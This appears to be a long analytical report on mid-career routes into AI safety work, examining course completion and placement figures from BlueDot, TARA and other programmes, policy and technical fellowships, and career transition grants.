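| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 63 people who attended at least once | Not defined | 48% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 60 people who attended at least once | Not defined | 63% |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 people admitted | Attended 10 of 14 Saturdays and did a project | 90% |

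In a 2025 notice to local groups, AI Safety Collab advertised a 63% completion rate, the same as the German group's for summer 2024. That rate excludes people who never attended. The German group had accepted 82 people, of whom 38 (46%) finished. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended a session, although nearly all of them had confirmed their places.

The best figures on people in work come from BlueDot's March 2024 course, where professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for school pupils. Professionals also missed fewer scheduled sessions, with an average of 1.8 against 3.2 for undergraduates. Jones suggests that people with jobs have more regular timetables, and that those who sign up for a course may be more serious about it than the average student.

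These averages do not give a completion rate. An average of 7.6 could mean that nearly everyone stopped after seven or eight sessions, or that most people attended all 12 and the rest attended none. BlueDot also put all professionals in one group, so a 24-year-old in a first job counted the same as someone with 20 years' experience. The German figures mix students with professionals, and TARA does not identify the two people who failed to finish. The completion rate for mid-career people is therefore unknown for every course in the table.

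BlueDot appears to have published no completion rate for its current courses, which are shorter than before and no longer include a project phase. In March 2024, 93% of people with confirmed places attended the introductory meeting and 71% attended session 8, so attendance fell by about 3% a week. If it fell at the same rate now, a rough estimate is that nearly 80% of participants would attend the last session of a six-week course. The intensive version could do better because people set aside a whole week for it, but an emergency at work on one day would make them miss a fifth or a sixth of the course.

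BlueDot now gives a total of 12,000 people "trained" on its AGI Strategy page, but doesn't say whether this includes people who left early, so the total doesn't show how many finished.

### Why people in work drop out

No course has published a count of people's reasons for leaving. BlueDot relied mainly on interviews and feedback at the end of the course, which probably missed many people who had left. The feedback still points to several problems that would affect people with jobs.

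Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle to finishing. Technical reading often took longer than BlueDot had estimated, so a week planned for five hours could easily take more. BlueDot added a session in June 2024, and the share of people attending session 8 fell from 71% to 67%, which Jones partly attributed to the extra week. Projects were even harder to fit in, because participants had about 20 hours for them and several of BlueDot's suggested projects would have taken a beginner longer.

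The strongest applicants were often the busiest. Many had senior jobs, and some told BlueDot that they saw no need for a project because they already did similar work. A head of policy who attends every discussion but skips the project may have got everything they wanted from the course, yet would count as a failure if finishing required a project. Other people may leave because they have learned within a few evenings that AI safety work does not suit them, which is a useful result.

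Fixed meeting times also cause problems. Participants in the March 2024 course made 1,052 requests to change groups, either for one week or permanently. BlueDot could handle most of these automatically, which made it easier for people with unpredictable jobs to stay. But it also began removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Nadia could have lost her place if a major incident at the bank had kept her busy for a fortnight. The rule had no clear effect on attendance, partly because a software error wrongly removed some people.

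When several people leave the same group, the discussion also gets worse for those who remain, because it works much less well with three people than with eight. BlueDot therefore closed the smallest groups and moved their members to others. Some then had to meet at a different time with people they did not know, and both participants and discussion leaders complained. BlueDot had already caused similar disruption in March 2024 by forming new groups for the project phase. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* calls that decision a mistake.

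Difficulty matters most in technical courses. BlueDot's participants rated the interpretability reading higher than any other, but they also complained most about that week because many found it too hard. Some TARA participants felt held back by being paired with someone of a different skill level, though TARA had expected such pairs to learn from each other. One of the 19 people who finished TARA was less motivated to work in AI safety afterwards, and blamed the difficulty of the material.

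BlueDot considered charging a fee, which might discourage people who are not serious. Potential participants named maximum prices from $85 to $2,000, and several strong candidates said any cost would be a problem. Civil servants were especially likely to say this, because they earned less than technology workers and their employers would not cover the fee. BlueDot kept the course free. As a compromise, TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to everyone who finished.

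### How much does selection explain?

Open online courses typically lose more than 85% of the people who register. BlueDot's and TARA's completion rates are much higher, but the comparison is imperfect. Anyone can register for an open course with a few clicks, and many who do never start it, whereas BlueDot's participants had to apply, gain a place and confirm when they were free.

Counting only people who start a course makes the gap much smaller. Alison (2026), a large provider of free online courses, announced that 47% of people who started one of its courses in May finished it, its highest rate so far. The German AI safety course had completion rates of 48% and 63% among people who attended at least once. Alison's courses are often much shorter, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether groups help. But it suggests that much of the advantage of cohort courses comes from excluding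 people who were never likely to take part.

Completion rates for cohort courses in other fields vary widely. COUNTER, which sets standards for measuring the use of online library resources, ran an online course in which 19 people, or 86% of participants, completed every module and assignment (COUNTER, *Congratulations to our first Academy cohort*, 2025). The next round lasted 16 weeks and had an 80% completion rate (COUNTER, *Second Academy course sees high completion and positive impact*, 2026). In one round of DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering Buildcamp*, 11 of the 39 people who enrolled graduated, or 28%. COUNTER's participants could probably use what they learned at work straight away, whereas the engineering course required several hours of homework at a time and a project that met a minimum score.

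Student AI safety courses can lose many participants even with experienced discussion leaders. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes an introductory course that enrolled about 130 of more than 230 applicants and whose discussion leaders all had experience in AI safety research. About 60 participants (46%) were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Mid-career people might attend more regularly, as professionals did at BlueDot, but they also have less freedom to rearrange their schedules.

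In BlueDot's March 2024 figures, 7% of people who had found the course through a search engine dropped out, compared with 33% of those who had come through LinkedIn advertisements, though the LinkedIn group was small and its exact rate is unreliable. Both groups took the same course, so the difference must come largely from who they were or how much they wanted to be there. BlueDot's ratings of applicants, however, did not predict attendance. Of those it rated most highly, 28% missed at most one session, against 30% of the rest. People's reasons for applying seem to matter more than how impressive they look to the organisers.

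Course design also affects how many people finish. Between March and June 2024, BlueDot stopped reshuffling groups before the project phase, gave participants templates for planning and writing up their projects, and asked them to set weekly goals. The share who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. This was probably not because participants were more committed, since attendance in the earlier part of the course fell slightly over the same period.

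TARA asked its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA material alone. Their average answer was 42%, which implies that about eight of them would have finished without the Saturday meetings. People who enjoyed a course may exaggerate how much they needed it, though people also tend to be optimistic about finishing things alone. A better test would choose by lottery which suitable applicants get a group and give the rest the same reading and deadlines. BlueDot is large enough to do this and could also record each person's years of experience.

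## How many course graduates go on to work in AI safety?

The best figure comes from an online alignment course in 2022. Two years later, 123 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in about 20 people who would otherwise have done something else. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not explain where this figure comes from. No provider appears to have published a figure for mid-career people.

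### How BlueDot counted

Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the course from January 2022, some months before they and their colleagues founded BlueDot. Erwan published the follow-up in May 2024. Three weeks later, BlueDot Impact published its *Case for Support*, which used the result to help raise $5 million. BlueDot therefore had a reason to want a high number, though it disclosed enough about its method for readers to check parts of it.

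BlueDot Impact judged from people's applications that 18 of them already worked in AI safety. The applications included a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. For the later count, BlueDot searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", and surveyed alumni in January 2024.

"Working on AI safety" meant doing so roughly full time. BlueDot did not publish a list of employers or job types, or rules for difficult cases such as a PhD student, someone living on a grant, or an engineer at an AI company who spends half the week on safety. So some of the 123 may not have held AI safety roles in the strict sense.

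BlueDot reports a rise from 5% to 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%. To get 37%, it would have needed a total of between 329 and 336 people, so it may have left a few out or simply rounded wrongly. The 18 people who already worked in the field make a bigger difference. Without them, 105 of 324 people entered AI safety, or 32%. (This assumes that all 18 stayed, as BlueDot's subtraction implies.)

The total also includes people who accepted a place but never attended. If 70 of the 324 never attended and none of them entered the field, the rate among those who took part would be 41%. But if some of the 70 did enter the field, BlueDot's count of successes includes people who did not take the course.

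### The 20 and the 85

BlueDot grouped the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they either intended to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared these applications with what the 20 had done since and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By the end of the article, however, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20.

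The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Those who answered the survey said the course had helped them find roles sooner or do more good in them. BlueDot does not say how many answered or how many months they thought they had saved.

Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, would have been one of the 85, because she had decided on AI safety before she took a course. A tax lawyer who joined out of curiosity and ended up drafting AI legislation would have been one of the 20. Sorting people by their plans from before the course is sensible, because gratitude for the course can't have influenced those plans. But people often don't act on their plans, so some of the 85 might have stayed in their old jobs without the course, in which case it caused more than 20 moves.

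Some of the 20 might also have entered the field anyway. People who apply for a course on AI alignment are already curious about the subject, and those who had no career plans had not ruled out working on it. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people who had never considered AI risk began to take it seriously.

The count of 123 could also be too low or too high. An online search misses people with little public presence, which is common in government and security work, and anyone who made the move after early 2024. But BlueDot's own staff decided what counted, and they searched much harder for signs of AI safety work in 2024 than in 2022. Someone who was already doing a little safety work in 2022 but did not mention it would appear to be a newcomer.

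BlueDot's definition seems fairly generous when its count is compared with the growth of the whole field. McAleese counted 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025, so if growth was steady, the field had added roughly 300 by early 2024. One course would then have supplied the equivalent of a third of that growth. This is possible, since there were few other courses at the time and some newcomers replaced people who left. But BlueDot probably included students and independent researchers whom McAleese, who mainly counted staff at known organisations, left out.

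### What each newcomer cost

BlueDot Impact put the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student. If it counted all 342 people as students, the total was about £150,000:

342 × £440 = £150,480

£150,480 ÷ 105 newcomers = about £1,400 each

£150,480 ÷ 20 people redirected = about £7,500 each

The first figure attributes every move into the field to the course, and the second excludes any benefit from helping the other 85 people. If the course brought their moves forward by three months on average, the field also gained about 21 years of work. If only 12 of the 20 would have stayed out without the course, the cost per person redirected rises to about £12,500.

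The course later became more expensive. BlueDot Impact put the cost at £1,200 per student in 2023 and expected £550 in 2024. The table shows the cost per newcomer to the field, generously assuming that the same share of students entered it as in 2022.

| Year | Cost per student | Cost per newcomer | Cost per person redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £440 | £1,400 | £7,500 |
| 2023 | £1,200 | £3,900 | £20,500 |
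| 2024 (expected) | £550 | £1,800 | £9,400 |

These figures leave out the participants' time. BlueDot Impact described its early courses as taking about five hours a week for two to three months, or around 50 hours. At £20 an hour, 342 people's time would be worth £342,000, more than twice what BlueDot spent. Including it raises the cost to about £4,700 per newcomer and £24,600 per person redirected. The cost would be higher for experienced professionals, whose time is worth more. BlueDot does not say whether the £440 covers Richard Ngo's work on the curriculum or the discussion leaders' time.

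Later training could cost even more. Jones judged that participants in the June 2024 course learned the material very well, but the course did only an "okay" job of building skills. Most participants' ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones went from poor to okay. Many people therefore need more training before an employer will hire them. ML4Good (2026), which runs AI safety bootcamps, expects applicants to have taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course.

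If 35 of the 105 newcomers went on to a fellowship that cost £20,000 per person, the fellowships would have cost £700,000, nearly five times as much as the course. The fellowship providers, and anyone who gave these 35 people a grant, would probably count them as successes too. Adding up different programmes' published totals would therefore count some people two or three times.

### "25% of our graduates"

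In November 2026, BlueDot Impact claimed on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it had counted or explain how it knew what they were doing. An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes criticised BlueDot for these omissions, and BlueDot does not appear to have replied publicly.

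The term "impactful" could cover much more than AI safety, including biosecurity jobs and new companies. It might also include short contracts, fellowships, new duties in an existing job, and moves between AI safety organisations. In 2022, by contrast, BlueDot separated out the people who already worked in the field.

The rate also depends on whether it counts everyone who started a course or only those who finished. If 70% of people finish and 25% of graduates find a role in AI safety, those graduates are 17.5% of the people who started. If the 25% is a share of survey respondents and many graduates did not answer, the share of starters known to have found a role is even lower.

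The homepage also gives a total of more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of that is more than 2,500. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well. Unless nearly all of them are BlueDot graduates who found a role soon after a course, the 25% figure must either include roles outside AI safety or cover far fewer than 10,000 alumni.

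The percentage has not changed as the number of alumni has grown. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, recorded the same 25% in March 2026, when BlueDot listed just over 6,000 alumni. Many of those who joined after March had less than six months to find a role before November. BlueDot may have repeated the calculation and got the same answer, or it may be using an old figure.

BlueDot Impact has published one other total, reporting in 2025 that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained worked in "high-impact jobs". This is 20% of everyone trained, including people on the biosecurity course, regardless of when they found the job. BlueDot gave no method for this figure either.

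| Date of claim | People counted | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 342 people offered places in 2022 | Working roughly full time on AI safety after two years | 36% |
| 2025 | About 5,000 people trained in any course | In "high-impact jobs" | About 20% |
| March and November 2026 | "Graduates", number not given | Landed "impactful roles" within six months | 25% |

Jones explained in October 2024 that career results take a long time to appear, because people often need more training before they can contribute much. The BlueDot course team therefore judged its work by attendance, ratings and projects. By that reasoning, six months is too soon to see most career changes, so a rate of 25% would be surprisingly high. Jones also mentioned an internal project to measure impact more directly, but BlueDot does not seem to have published the results.

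### Governance courses, other providers and experienced people

BlueDot Impact has run a governance course since 2023 but has published no placement rate for it. Its account of that year quotes one participant who said they could now hold their own in conversations with AI governance experts, and another who had found a research partner. The *Case for Support* mentions alumni who helped develop Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, so some graduates clearly reach influential jobs.

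Evidence on experienced professionals is just as limited. BlueDot Impact tells engineers that "many" alumni have moved from industry into safety roles at leading AI companies, but gives no number. Its interview "Quitting FinTech for AI Safety" is with Milos Borenovic, who left financial technology and became chief product officer of the start-up Lucid Computing.

The overall result from 2022, that 105 of 342 people entered the field, could hide a large difference between professionals and students. Suppose 100 of the 342 were mid-career. If 10 of them and 95 of the others entered the field, the rates would be 10% and 39%. If the numbers were instead 50 and 55, the rates would be 50% and 23%.

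Either students or professionals could be more likely to go on to work in AI safety after a course. Many students graduate within two years and have to find a job anyway, so a course only has to change which job they look for, while a professional with a mortgage has to give up a job. But professionals attended BlueDot's later sessions more regularly than students did, and employers are short of people who can already lead work. BlueDot collected every participant's CV in 2022, so it could calculate separate rates for students and professionals without contacting anyone.

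No comparable follow-up seems to exist for TARA, the Center for AI Safety's course or the local groups in Germany. TARA could look up its 19 finishers in an afternoon, though such a small group would give only a rough estimate. If six of them had moved into AI safety, the rate would be 32%, but the true rate for similar people could plausibly be from 15% to 54%.

### Why the 2022 rate may not apply today

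Erwan expected later courses to achieve more than the 2022 one, and they have improved. In 2022, the curriculum was a fixed reading list, and discussion leaders had only a few open-ended questions. BlueDot Impact struggled to find enough leaders and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. BlueDot says that by 2024 it tested leaders in a mock discussion before hiring them and adapted the curriculum in response to feedback. Participants can now also apply for grants and individual advice, which may help graduates get their next job as much as the course does.

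BlueDot Impact also selects people differently now. It accepted 76% of applicants in 2022, but by April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants to the governance course. It looks for people who are already applying for roles, writing, or talking to people in the field, and tells applicants to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" This selection should raise the share of graduates who find a role within six months, even if the course itself makes no difference.

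The same rule would probably have excluded many of the 20 people BlueDot believes it redirected in 2022, since they had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. The course may now place more of its graduates in AI safety while redirecting fewer people, so the estimate of £7,500 per person redirected should not be used for current courses.

BlueDot's growth makes it even less likely that the 2022 rate still holds. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. If 31% of them had entered AI safety, as 105 of 342 did in 2022, the field would have gained almost 1,100 people from that year's courses, as many as McAleese counted in the entire field in September 2025. Some of the 3,500 took the biosecurity course, but excluding them would not change the conclusion.

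Competition for jobs has also increased. Thousands of people have now studied alignment in a group, whereas few had in 2022. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* said employers could hire the top 1% of applicants, and suggested that they recruit jointly or share lists of qualified people. There are more jobs than in 2022, but a course certificate probably distinguishes an applicant less than it did then.

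A reasonable guess, based on BlueDot Impact's own estimates, is that 10 to 15% of its recent course participants enter AI safety within about two years. Around late 2025, BlueDot put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 2,000, when it had trained roughly 5,000 people. If half of the field had taken one of its courses, 1,000 of those 5,000, or 20%, would have been working in AI safety. The share who entered the field after a course is lower, because half is probably too high and some participants already worked in AI safety when they enrolled. Experienced professionals with skills that employers lack could do considerably better, but nobody has published figures on whether they do.

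## Which fellowships and residencies take experienced professionals?

Experienced professionals have the most choice in American policy work. The Horizon Fellowship and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) fellowship both have a senior level, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs a fellowship that people can combine with a job. Other fields offer less choice. The new residency for generalists mainly serves people early in their careers, and much of a recent group on the best-known engineering course were academics or people already in AI safety.

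A fellow works for months under someone who already has a job in the field. That supervisor can later give a reference, which AI safety employers value highly. The host can also assess a possible recruit during those months, sometimes while another organisation pays the salary. If the fellow is a poor fit, the arrangement ends on a date both sides agreed in advance. Three months of full-time work comes to more than 400 hours, which gives an employer more evidence than a part-time course of 25 to 40 hours can.

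### Government and policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places people who understand AI, biotechnology or other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon pays the fellows and the host directs their work. They need expertise in a technology but no policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 group, the first with a senior level:

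| Level | Typical experience | Base salary (yearly) | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, with extensive leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits, and those at the two higher levels can apply for a second term. Horizon expects senior fellows to lead projects and advise senior officials.

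The schedule suits people with jobs. From January to March, fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach possible hosts, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Nearly all find a host, and most get more than one offer. Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, could therefore stay at her bank until she knew where she would be placed. The drawback is the wait, since people who applied by the August 2026 deadline will typically start work in summer 2027.

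Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship. The 2025 cohort of 27 fellows was the largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Between 2022 and early 2026, Horizon placed more than 80 people (Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*). Some were probably still in their placements, so the 90% may represent 50 to 75 people. These alumni include people in biotechnology and other fields, but can't yet include anyone from the senior level. Some of them would have found such jobs anyway.

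In July 2026, Horizon took applications for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster programme for people who can be useful to the executive branch from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000 for people with roughly two to six years of relevant experience, and from $250,000 for those with 10 to 15 or more. Cybersecurity experience counts as relevant, so a security specialist with five years' experience could earn at least $40,000 a year more than as an ordinary Horizon fellow.

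Horizon also runs a remote, part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring, training and help with applications but no full-time placement. Horizon designed it partly for mid-career people who need money and contacts during a transition of 3 to 12 months, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The second group had 45 participants, and by early 2026 Horizon had approved 15 career grants (Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*). Horizon has not said how many participants found AI policy jobs.

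IAPS, a think tank, offers a much shorter post, the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which runs for 12 weeks from 22 February and will take up to 45 people. Senior fellows receive $24,000 and others $18,000 for full-time work, equivalent to $104,000 and $78,000 a year. IAPS does not say how much experience makes someone senior. It requires no technical or policy experience, but looks for good judgement and some fluency in the AI issues it works on.

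IAPS fellows choose between a research track and an applied track. On the research track, they write a substantial piece of policy research with a supervisor. On the applied track, they do practical work such as running workshops or assessing grant applications. IAPS recommends the applied track to people from government, operations, events or grantmaking who want to use their existing skills to gain AI policy experience. This is one of the few fellowships where an experienced programme manager would not have to present themselves as a researcher.

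The IAPS fellowship takes very senior people. Yvette Bourcicot had spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy, most recently as a senior civilian official in the US Army, before she joined to work on implementing state AI safety laws. Another fellow, Dave Banerjee, wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and has since become a researcher at IAPS.

The IAPS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, which is a short time to learn a field, finish a project and find a job. More than half of the most recent fellows extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks. IAPS also provides weekly coaching and sometimes extra money for the transition. It names employers that have hired its alumni, including the research organisation RAND, but does not report how many alumni found jobs.

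The Centre for the Governance of AI has a similar three-month fellowship in Washington, the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. It starts on 18 January 2027 and pays $21,000, which is between the two IAPS rates.

### A policy fellowship alongside a job

FAS's AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship takes an average of five hours a week from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. The $5,000 stipend works out at about $45 an hour. FAS wants early- to mid-career professionals with little experience of public policy, from fields such as law, cybersecurity, industry and technical AI research.

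Applicants must already have a concrete policy idea and a believable way to get it adopted. Nadia might propose that AI companies report attempted thefts of their models to a government agency. She would have to work out which agency could receive the reports, whether it would need a new law and who would object. During the fellowship she would publish a memo on the proposal and start talking to the people who could carry it out. FAS provides training, editing, introductions and a monthly meeting with a mentor.

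Five hours a week is realistic for someone with a demanding job, but FAS also planned a retreat in California from Wednesday 4 to Saturday 7 November and an event in Washington in the last week of February. Most fellows would therefore need several days of leave. FAS may excuse people from compulsory sessions in exceptional circumstances.

A supervisor can judge less from about 110 hours of work than from a full-time fellowship. Still, Nadia would finish with a published memo and some contacts in Washington without risking her salary. FAS gives no figures on what earlier fellows did next, and this group has not finished.

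### Operations and programme management

Kairos runs the Generator Residency with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California, to address the shortage of generalists. They planned for 15 to 30 residents, and 27 took part in the first round, from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents designed and ran their own projects with advice from experienced staff, and received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel.

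Some of this work resembled an ordinary job. One resident was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of the time on recruitment, while another did the same job for a team leader at Constellation. A third interviewed more than ten AI safety managers about their difficulties, then began testing a workshop series on managing people (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*). Employers can learn a lot about an operations candidate from work like this, especially if they supervised it.

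The organisers hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time roles at organisations they consider impactful within 12 months. That period ends in August 2027, and no job results for the first group appear to be public. Selected residents could continue their projects for another three months, so a count taken this autumn would have missed some people who had not started looking for work.

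The residency is mainly for junior people, so it is a doubtful choice for someone who has already run a department. In a forum comment, Ochotnicka called it a fantastic first step but wanted something for people with decades of experience who can't move to California for 6 to 12 weeks. Ochotnicka had also heard, without proof, that 6,000 people applied. SPAR, which Kairos also runs, did have that many applicants, so the rumour may come from a mix-up between the two programmes.

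Experienced operations staff may do better to apply for jobs directly. Joping Chai, a panellist at the event *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Chai came from outside the AI safety community and had worked at a consultancy, at a technology company and in Singapore's public service.

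Two of the Generator residents organised the Lateral Workshop, which requires a much smaller commitment from senior people. It was due to run in Berkeley from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 September, so participants would need only one or two days of leave. The organisers planned to show them where their experience might be useful, introduce them to organisations and provide some support afterwards. Three days is enough to make contacts, but hardly enough for anyone to judge a person's work.

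Outside AI safety, the School for Moral Ambition, co-founded by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, runs fellowships designed for mid-career people. It pays them to leave their jobs and work on a problem it has chosen. Its first fellowships, in 2024, dealt with tobacco and alternatives to meat. The topics change, so anyone hoping to work on AI would need to check the current list. The AI safety field could use the same approach for operations by recruiting a group of experienced managers, paying them for some months and placing them with organisations that are short of senior staff.

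### Technical retraining

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time course in London for people who want to do technical safety work. It lasts five weeks, or four for those who already know the basics of neural networks. Participants usually program in pairs. They build a small language model, study what happens inside such models, train systems by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good results) and write tests of what models can do. They spend the last week on a project.

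ARENA expects applicants to program well in Python and to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. The course pays no stipend but covers travel, accommodation and meals. Participants share a building with Apollo Research and other AI safety organisations, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

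ARENA's round in May and June 2026 attracted 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. ARENA reports that earlier rounds leaned towards mid-career software engineers, but only four of these 26 had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers. Eight were doctoral students, and another eight were already doing AI safety work or had come from a fellowship. Several had left, or wanted to leave, academic careers in fields such as epidemiology and particle physics. The group was not necessarily young, since a postdoctoral researcher can have ten years of work behind them.

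Participants rated their own skill at testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. On average, they estimated that learning everything alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. Both measures rely on self-assessment. One participant doubted that the course was much faster than self-study, but valued the structure and motivation it gave them to learn the material at all. A software engineer who needs the same structure but can't leave work could take TARA's Saturday course instead.

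On the last day of ARENA, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA. The last day is too early to judge the course, though, because many people use it to prepare for a longer fellowship.

### Relocation, citizenship and time off work

Most of these programmes assume that people can stop working and live somewhere else for a while:

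| Programme | Place | Time | Legal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Washington | Full-time after part-time training | Some government posts require US citizenship |
| Horizon Rapid Response | Nearly always Washington | Full-time | US citizenship |
| IAPS | Two weeks in Washington, then there, London or remote | Full-time, with a few part-time places | No work visas for the US or UK |
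| GovAI, Washington | Washington | Normally full-time | Right to work in the US |
| FAS | Mostly remote, with two trips | 5 hours a week | None listed |
| Generator Residency | Berkeley | Full-time | Visa sponsorship for most foreigners, not guaranteed |
| ARENA | London | Full-time for 4–5 weeks | ARENA pays for a travel visa if needed |

Citizenship is the only condition that applicants can't meet in time, even with money and planning. It excludes most of the world's professionals from Rapid Response and many other government posts. Europeans and others without US work authorization can still do the IAPS fellowship remotely if IAPS can legally hire in their country and they can get a visa for the two weeks in Washington.

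Relocation probably excludes more of the people who would otherwise qualify. Horizon pays up to $3,000 towards a move, which might cover a single person's costs. It won't do much for a family with two children at school and a partner who has a job, particularly when the post may last only a year. Even a few weeks can be too much. ARENA selected 35 people for its summer round, of whom eight could not attend for various personal reasons. (Elsewhere it puts the number of offers at 30, so fewer may have withdrawn.)

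A short programme can also cost more than a longer one. Suppose someone earning $150,000 a year takes unpaid leave. In twelve weeks as a senior fellow at IAPS, they would lose about $34,600 in salary and receive $24,000, a net loss of $10,600 before tax. In five weeks at ARENA, they would lose $14,400 in salary, although they would pay nothing for food or housing. If their employer refused leave, they would have to resign to take part.

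Long notice periods can also conflict with start dates. ARENA told applicants its decisions on 15 April for a course starting on 25 May, less than six weeks later. IAPS expects to finish its selection in early December, about 11 weeks before the fellowship begins. Senior staff who must give three months' notice could miss the start of either programme, and at IAPS they would miss part of the two weeks in Washington, when fellows meet most of their contacts. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November for placements that typically begin the following summer, which gives senior staff more time to leave their jobs.

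## Who pays for career transitions, and on what terms?

A professional who wants to leave a job and spend some months moving into AI safety can apply to two main funders. BlueDot Impact pays $20,000 to $200,000 towards a full-time transition, while Coefficient Giving supports a wider range of plans, including degrees and part-time study. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for retraining until it closed in August 2026.

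### BlueDot's Career Transition Grants

According to BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, the organisation was still designing its career transition grants in March 2026, for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers. In April, it offered them only to its course participants, alumni, discussion leaders and active community members. It has since dropped this condition, so people who have never taken a BlueDot course can apply.

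BlueDot's application takes about 45 minutes, not counting preparation. Applicants describe their recent work, their plans for the grant, what they expect to produce, how the work could reduce catastrophic risks, and how much money they need and for how long. They also send samples of their best work. Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, can't publish how she stopped attacks on her bank, but BlueDot lets applicants explain evidence from another field instead, and it may contact a reference.

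Applicants need a serious idea and a way to test it, but not a fixed career plan. Nadia might plan to talk to fifteen people who protect AI companies' models in the first month, and to publish an analysis of how attackers could steal a model by the end of the third month. She would then ask some of the fifteen whether work like this would get her an interview. If most said no, she could switch to writing security standards.

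BlueDot Impact's staff first check whether another of its grants would fit better, such as a Seed Grant for people starting an organisation or a Media Grant for journalists and other writers. If an application looks promising, staff may study a work sample, ask a question or consult an expert. They interview selected applicants about any remaining doubts. The decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot and the applicant then agree on the amount, the length of the grant and any milestones.

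Recipients must work on their transition full-time and can't keep a part-time job. Every week they send BlueDot a short update on what they produced, what they learned and which decisions they face. They also talk regularly with a member of staff about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and they write a short report at the end. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return whatever money is left. Weekly updates could keep someone who works alone from spending months on a failing plan, though an experienced manager may find them excessive.

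BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia. China and India alone have about a third of the world's population. The rule concerns where the money goes, so an Indian engineer living in London could presumably still apply. BlueDot also rarely pays for a master's degree or a PhD, because it thinks most people have a more direct way into the field.

BlueDot counts professional achievements, which helps people with demanding jobs, but it also wants evidence that applicants have recently taken steps towards working in AI safety. That is probably the hardest requirement for these people to meet. A parent who works 50 hours a week may have had only a few free evenings for such steps.

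BlueDot had awarded 84 of these grants by November 2026, or about ten a month if it made the first in the spring. The grants total $5.3 million, which includes biosecurity. BlueDot does not say how many people applied or how many recipients were mid-career, so an applicant can't estimate their chances.

### Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding

Coefficient Giving started a programme in 2020 to fund graduate study, mainly for people early in their careers. It later opened the programme explicitly to more experienced people and to other activities, such as unpaid internships, independent study and professional certificates. Its examples of suitable applicants include a management consultant who wants three months to explore different roles and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look into AI safety.

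When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, widened the programme, it still expected graduate study to account for a large share of the grants. It recommended $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year. That sum had to cover students as well as professionals, and biosecurity as well as AI, so experienced people moving into AI safety may have received well under $1 million a year. BlueDot's new grants have already reached more than twice the $2.2 million yearly total.

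The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV and academic transcripts. Some applicants also have a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks but warns that some applications take longer. Applicants with a deadline can ask for a faster decision.

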